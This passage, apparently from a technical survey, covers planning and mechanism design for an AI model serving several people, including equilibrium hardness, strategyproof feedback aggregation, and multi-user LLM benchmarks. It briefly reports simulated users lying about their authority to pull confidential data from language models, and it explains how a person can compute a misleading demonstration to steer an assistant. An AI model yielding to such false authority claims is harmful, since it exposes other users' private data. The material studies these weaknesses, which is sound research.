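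Golowich and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem, but they assumed ETH, so the proof no longer holds. Under SH, the rule that Brunner and colleagues proved may recover a slightly weaker bound. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) covers another class of single-agent problems. A POMDP is usually called decodable if a short recent history identifies the current state.

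### Sharing observations when payoffs differ

Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, extend this method to several players. They apply the observability condition to the players' combined observations, so no single player's observations have to satisfy it. They also require the players to share information according to a fixed rule.

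Neither shared information nor informative joint observations alone makes equilibria easy to compute. If players share everything but the observations are uninformative, even a team faces an ordinary POMDP. If the joint observations are informative but stay private, one player may see the whole state but be unable to tell the other, who still faces a POMDP, as in the construction that Bernstein and colleagues used for teams. Liu and Zhang proved that in both cases even approximate equilibria are PSPACE-hard to compute, including in cooperative and zero-sum games.

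With both requirements, their algorithm builds on the coordinator method:

1. Separate the common information from what each player still knows privately.
2. Keep only a recent window of the common information.
3. Treat each possible window as a visible state, in which the players choose prescriptions instead of actions.
4. Work backward from the last step and solve one small game for each window.

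The steps are separate only if the common belief does not depend on the players' past strategies, which is the same condition that Nayyar and colleagues needed. The small games have polynomial size, and their payoffs determine what the algorithm can find:

| Payoffs | What the algorithm finds in quasi-polynomial time |
|---|---|
| Identical | An approximate Nash equilibrium, but the best joint policy only with extra structure |
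| Zero-sum | An approximate Nash equilibrium |
| General-sum | An approximate correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium |

In all three cases, running time is measured relative to the size of the tables. For general-sum games, the algorithm does not find a Nash equilibrium, because computing one in each of the small games would again be PPAD-hard. The players therefore need a shared source of randomness, or a mediator, to carry out the policy the algorithm finds.

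A team's best joint policy is harder to find because choosing the best pair of prescriptions for a single window is already NP-hard with two players. Liu and Zhang show that the problem becomes tractable if, for example, one player's private information always includes the other's, or if the state and the reward split into a separate part for each player.

They prove that the algorithm works for five patterns of sharing:

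- Everyone shares all observations and actions immediately.
- Everyone shares them one step later.
- One player shares observations immediately and the other one step later, and all past actions are public.
- One player controls the state and shares immediately, while the other's observations arrive after a fixed delay.
- Nobody's actions affect the state, and everyone shares observations after a fixed delay.

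The delay has to be a constant, or at most grow with the logarithm of the horizon.

A household could meet these requirements for facts about the world. If the brother, the sister and the assistant enter every observation and action in a common log by the next day, they follow the second pattern. Office software that shows everyone the same tickets and calendar entries can also produce this pattern. Reports about meals or deadlines tend to be informative too, but the full condition is demanding because the state has to include everything that affects the future, and the pooled observations must help to distinguish all of it.

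Each sibling's private preferences, $\theta$, are part of the state. The observability condition can still hold, because it applies to everyone's combined observations and each sibling observes their own $\theta$. But the sharing rule would then have to record both values of $\theta$ accurately in the log, even if the siblings didn't want to share them. If $\theta$ stays private, what a log entry reveals about it depends on its writer's strategy, and the algorithm's steps are no longer separate.

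Liu and Zhang's theorem treats the sharing of information, even of facts, as part of the rules of the game. But a brother who wants to keep costs down might leave a bad Sunday out of the log. If people can choose what to write, each entry becomes a move in the game, and the planner needs incentive constraints like those for Ana and Ben.

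## Consequences for an assistant that serves several people

If the brother can leave a bad Sunday out of the log, whoever builds the family's assistant has to decide how it should treat what people tell it. The builder has four main options:

| Design | What the planner computes | What it assumes about the people | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play an equilibrium | A Bayes–Nash or perfect Bayesian equilibrium | Everyone follows the same equilibrium | Fast planning, and control over which equilibrium people follow |
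| Commit to a published rule | The best rule under which honesty pays | People trust the rule and see that lying won't help | Some total value, and the freedom to reconsider |
| Treat people as noisy but not strategic | The best response to a fixed model of their behavior | Their choices reflect only their preferences and random mistakes | Protection against exaggeration |
| Restrict the setting so that honesty pays | Each person's preferences, inferred from their own work | Their own work matters much more to them than the assistant's later help | Uses where the assistant does most of the work |

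Playing an equilibrium fits the multi-principal game best, but finding one is PPAD-hard even when there are only two humans and each acts once. The people must also settle on the same equilibrium. For example, if two siblings each follow the equilibrium in which the other phones the care agency, neither of them calls.

A published rule like the one for Ana and Ben makes honesty the best choice on average if the assistant's prior is right and each person expects the other to be honest. A stricter rule makes honesty best whatever the others do, but it can greatly reduce welfare. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this tradeoff for language models trained on people's comparisons of possible answers. With $k$ people giving feedback, any training method with the stricter guarantee achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible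 welfare in the worst case, or 10% for ten people.

Without such a guarantee, one person can ruin the result for everyone by overstating a preference about something nobody really cares about. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose using the median of people's estimated weights on each feature. If three people's weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the median is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 if the third person claims 100. Their method makes honesty nearly optimal given enough data about each person, but they also have to assume that the assistant can adjust each feature independently of the others.

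An assistant that treats people as noisy typically assumes that person $i$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$p(a\mid\theta_i)\propto e^{\lambda R_i(a;\theta_i)},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes. With $\lambda=5$, a person choosing between options worth 0.6 and 0.4 picks the better one about 73% of the time. The assistant then faces a POMDP, as in the Minecraft game. If ten people have ten types each and the types are independent, it can track them with 100 probabilities, ten for each person. Planning is still PSPACE-hard in the worst case, but the assistant no longer has to find an equilibrium. The danger is that it takes Ben's exaggerated report as evidence that he really does want staples.

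A builder can combine these designs. For example, a family's assistant might treat everyday requests as honest but noisy, and divide the care budget by a published rule.

### How Gibbard's theorem enters

Fickinger and colleagues explore the last design in the table in two 2020 papers on multi-principal assistance games. They start from a theorem Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. They call a mechanism straightforward if every person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. If people care almost only about what the robot does afterward, their demonstrations work like ballots, and Gibbard's theorem applies. A deterministic mechanism can then be straightforward only if it allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide.

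Gibbard extended the result to random mechanisms in 1978. Apart from some technical conditions, a random mechanism can be straightforward only if it chooses at random among mechanisms that each either have two possible outcomes or let one person pick from a set of lotteries. For example, the siblings could draw lots to decide whose favorite care plan the assistant follows. Neither could gain by lying, but the assistant would never choose a compromise that was nobody's favorite.

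Fickinger and colleagues showed in their second paper that a good lie can be computed efficiently when the assistant uses a common method of learning from demonstrations, which matches the average features of everything people show it. Suppose the sister wants 70% of visits to be in the morning, and her brother's demonstration has 50%. If she demonstrates 90%, the average is exactly what she wants. In longer tasks, the best misleading demonstration is the solution to a least-squares problem, which a computer can find in polynomial time. So even if equilibria are hard to find, one person can still manipulate the assistant once they know what the others have shown it.

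### The bandit apprentice game

The first paper studies a game in which people lose reward by giving misleading demonstrations. It has $N$ humans and $M$ options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each human knows what every arm is worth to them, and each human's values are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In each round, the robot pulls an arm itself or lets one of the humans pull one. It sees which arm the human pulls but not the reward they get. The robot tries to maximize the humans' average reward.

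Learning is difficult here even if everyone is honest. Suppose the sister values three care plans at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the brother values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle plan has the highest total, 0.8, but each sibling always chooses their own favorite, so the robot never sees anyone choose the middle one. If it settles on either favorite, it loses 0.1 per round in reward averaged over the siblings. Guessing the middle plan isn't safe either, because siblings with values of 0.6, 0, 0.4 and 0.4, 0, 0.6 would make the same choices, and for them the middle plan is worthless. Fickinger and colleagues proved that with several humans, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while a robot with one perfectly rational human loses nothing.

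They then considered humans who may try to mislead the robot. Each human pulls an arm $T$ times, and the robot then acts once. Let $R^*$ be the value of a human's best arm and $\Delta^*$ the gap between it and the next best. If

$$T>\frac{R^*}{(1-\gamma)\Delta^*},$$

then any strategy that picks the best arm in less than a fraction $\gamma$ of the pulls is worse than an honest one. For the sister, $R^*=0.6$ and $\Delta^*=0.2$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 0.6/(0.1 × 0.2) = 30. If she has more than 30 pulls and is dishonest in over a tenth of them, she gives up more than 0.6, but the robot's one action can't be worth more than 0.6 to her.

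This argument assumes that her choices don't affect her brother's. If he picked her favorite plan whenever she had just picked the middle one, she would give up 0.2 and gain 0.6.

Fewer pulls suffice if the robot counts each person's most frequent choice as their vote and picks the plan with the most votes. To change her vote, the sister would have to avoid her favorite in at least half of her pulls, so seven pulls are enough to make honesty her best strategy. In general, if the best arm is worth less than $C$ and beats the others by more than $\varepsilon$, then $T>2C/\varepsilon$ is enough.

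### When people's own work keeps them honest

The second paper extends this idea to longer tasks. As in multi-principal apprenticeship learning, people care about both their own demonstration and what the robot does later. Here the demonstration is work that earns them a reward, and they weight it $\beta$ times as much as the robot's part. In the earlier notation, $\beta=\alpha_h/(1-\alpha_h)$.

Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism collegial if people earn a large enough share of the reward through their own work. They proved that every mechanism is straightforward if

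$$\beta>\frac{M}{\gamma}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible reward, and $\gamma$ is now the smallest gap between a person's best reward and any lower one. If all rewards are whole numbers, $\beta>M$ is enough, because the gap is at least 1.

Suppose the three care plans are worth 6, 4 and 0 to the sister. Her largest reward is 6 and the gap between her top two plans is 2, so the bound is 6/2 = 3. At $\beta=3.5$, she loses at least 3.5 × 2 = 7 by demonstrating the wrong plan and could gain at most 6 from the assistant's choice. She therefore demonstrates her real favorite, whatever her brother does and however the assistant combines their demonstrations.

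The paper defines $M$ as the largest reward for a single step, but a lie can change everything the assistant does afterward. In a task with several steps, $M$ therefore has to be the largest total reward, and $\gamma$ has to be the gap between the best total and the next best. If the assistant chooses a plan ten times after a single demonstration, the sister could receive a total reward of up to 60, and the bound rises to 30.

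This condition is hard to meet. If every month matters equally, a bound of 3 means the sister has to run the care herself for more than three months for each month the assistant takes over. An assistant that learns for one month and then works for five years has a $\beta$ of only 1/60. In a simulation with two people on a grid, the person who was free to mislead the robot became honest only when $\beta$ was above about 100.

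A smaller $\beta$ can still help. Suppose three people vote among three plans and the assistant breaks ties at random. One of them values the plans at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for her second and third choices. If only the result matters, an honest vote creates a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average, while voting for her second choice gives her 0.4. If $\beta=1$, she also receives the plan she votes for, so honesty gives her 0.5 + 1/3 ≈ 0.83 and lying gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that a person has some reason to lie for one third of all possible sets of values when $\beta=0$, but for only one ninth when $\beta=1$.

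Honest demonstrations still reveal only people's favorites. The second paper proposes learning full rankings by letting people choose repeatedly and rewarding only choices they haven't made before. Impatient people then choose their options in order from best to worst. The robot gives each option 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third, and picks options with probabilities proportional to their points. It may stop early and pick completely at random, which happens half the time overall.

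With $M$ options, the best possible welfare is at most on the order of $\sqrt{M\log M}$ times what this method achieves. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the method can still do poorly in simple cases. For the siblings' three plans, it picks the compromise about 30% of the time, slightly less often than a uniformly random choice would.

### Does worst-case hardness matter in practice?

A skeptic could object that hardness proofs rely on games that encode tilings or circuits, and that a family's care schedule is unlikely to resemble these games. The best evidence for this objection is that some programs play well in games far too large to solve exactly.

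*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes one of them, Pluribus, which learned six-player poker by playing against copies of itself. Computing its basic strategy took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. During play, it searched for improvements to that strategy, allowing for opponents who might change theirs later in the hand. According to Carnegie Mellon University, it beat a group of 13 professionals, who played five at a time, over 10,000 hands.

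Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe, often with more than $10^{20}$ possible actions per turn. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without human data, and it reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. The closest evidence for assistants comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, whose Minecraft assistant helped real players despite an enormous number of possible goals.

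These successes show that PPAD- or NEXP-hardness is no reason to give up on building useful assistants, though the programs may not have found equilibria. Pluribus's learning method is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. *Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2020) reports that a method from the same family came close to equilibrium in a tiny three-player poker game (Kuhn poker) but not in a larger one (Leduc hold 'em).

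Even a program that finds an equilibrium might find a different one than the other players do. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which players choose points on a ring and want to be as far apart as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes an equilibrium separately, their points probably won't be evenly spaced.

DORA had this problem in seven-player Diplomacy. One copy of DORA did poorly among six programs trained on human games, even though one such program did extremely badly against six copies of DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play may lead to equilibria that don't fit how people play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a remedy that penalizes a program for departing too far from human play.

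The family's assistant also does worse when the siblings misunderstand their part of the plan, whereas the poker program Pluribus profits from its opponents' mistakes. The assistant's success is harder to measure than a poker program's because the siblings' true satisfaction is private, while anyone can count the chips after a game. If Ben has lied about his preferences, the assistant may appear to be serving him perfectly when it is not.

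### People don't compute equilibria either

The opposite objection is that equilibrium analysis assumes people calculate more than they do. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people in 2,416 two-player games with two actions per player. They scored each theory on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and a neural network trained on the data gets 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A simple model scored 82% by assuming that people avoid risk, make mistakes and respond as if their opponent chose at random. Letting the model's parameters vary with the game raised its score to 97%.

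*General Social Agents* (2025) found a similar weakness. In 1,500 games with 4,500 people, AI agents grounded in behavioral theory predicted choices better than selected Nash equilibria did.

Publishing a rule that makes honesty optimal is not enough to make people honest, which is a serious problem for an assistant that expects them to play an equilibrium. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026), parents ranked schools under a rule that never rewards lying, and only 26% reported the preferences the experimenters had assigned them. The rates were similar under two rules without that guarantee, at 29% and 23%.

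People also miss chances to benefit from acting strategically. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) analyzed 115 elections in which groups of four chose a leader. In 70% of them, at least one participant could have done better by changing what they submitted.

These results favor assistants that use a model of people's real behavior, but such a model can become outdated. Zhu and colleagues gave participants no feedback between games, so their data show how people play a game for the first time. Siblings who use an assistant for months can learn from the outcomes. Ben can notice, without computing an equilibrium, that he gets a better batch whenever he reports a low weight on paperclips. An assistant using a model fitted to his first reports would then misinterpret his later ones.

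### Experiments with several users

Several recent studies give one language model a group of users. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models in three kinds of situation. In the first, users with different levels of authority give conflicting instructions. In the others, the model guards confidential data or schedules a meeting. Among their findings:

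- GPT-5.6-Sol carried out 94.2% of instructions correctly when users agreed, but 86.8% when they conflicted.
- Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of requests.
- The best model at scheduling, GLM-5.3, found a valid meeting time in 80.1% of cases. It succeeded in 85.2% of cases when people disclosed their full availability and 75.0% when they disclosed only part of it.

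Some simulated users in the study lied about their authority to try to get confidential data, but none misstated their preferences to change a group decision. Yang and colleagues fixed the priorities in advance, and say that they tested compliance with explicit policies and left general preference aggregation to future work.

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on planning 650 trips for groups of two to six simulated travelers. Over three quarters of the tasks contained a conflict between travelers. The model had to ask about preferences, suggest compromises or split the group, and produce an itinerary. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified 64% of the travelers' preferences, and none of the other eight models identified more than 31%. For every model, the least satisfied traveler's score averaged less than 55% of the most satisfied traveler's. At most 12% of any model's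 itineraries passed all the feasibility checks.

These travelers keep quiet until the model asks them or a plan violates a strong preference, but they don't lie strategically. A plan loses 1 point for violating something a traveler wants to "avoid" and 2 points for something they "reject", so if travelers could lie, one who called every dislike a rejection would have more influence on a model that maximizes the group's score.

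Studies with real people also mostly rely on what participants say they want. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), a language model or a human novice mediated between two people in a dispute and could see both sides' stated preferences. Participants earned bonuses for achieving the goals they had called important, so there is no way to tell from the study whether someone misstated their goals from the start. Their rankings before and after the dispute had an average correlation of only 0.58, which suggests that stated preferences are unreliable even without lying.

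Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine in 2024 to find common ground in political discussions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that it writes candidate group statements from participants' written opinions and predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and participants then rank the top four statements themselves. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), groups that used the system moved closer to a common position. The robot in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) also aggregates stated opinions, and it settles conflicts by weighing users' arguments for and against each option.

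*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tests strategic misreporting, but the language models are the participants and a fixed algorithm makes the decision. Five agents ranked possible partners. Under the Boston mechanism, where lying can help, agents that misreported got partners they preferred to those they would have got by being honest. Under another mechanism that doesn't rule out gains from lying, few agents lied.

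*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) leaves misreporting to future work, and the review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) calls for tests of how well coordination between users withstands manipulated information. Following the school-choice experiment, researchers could assign participants preferences and pay them according to how well the outcome satisfies those preferences. They could then count how often people lie to a shared assistant and measure how much the lies reduce the other participants' pay.
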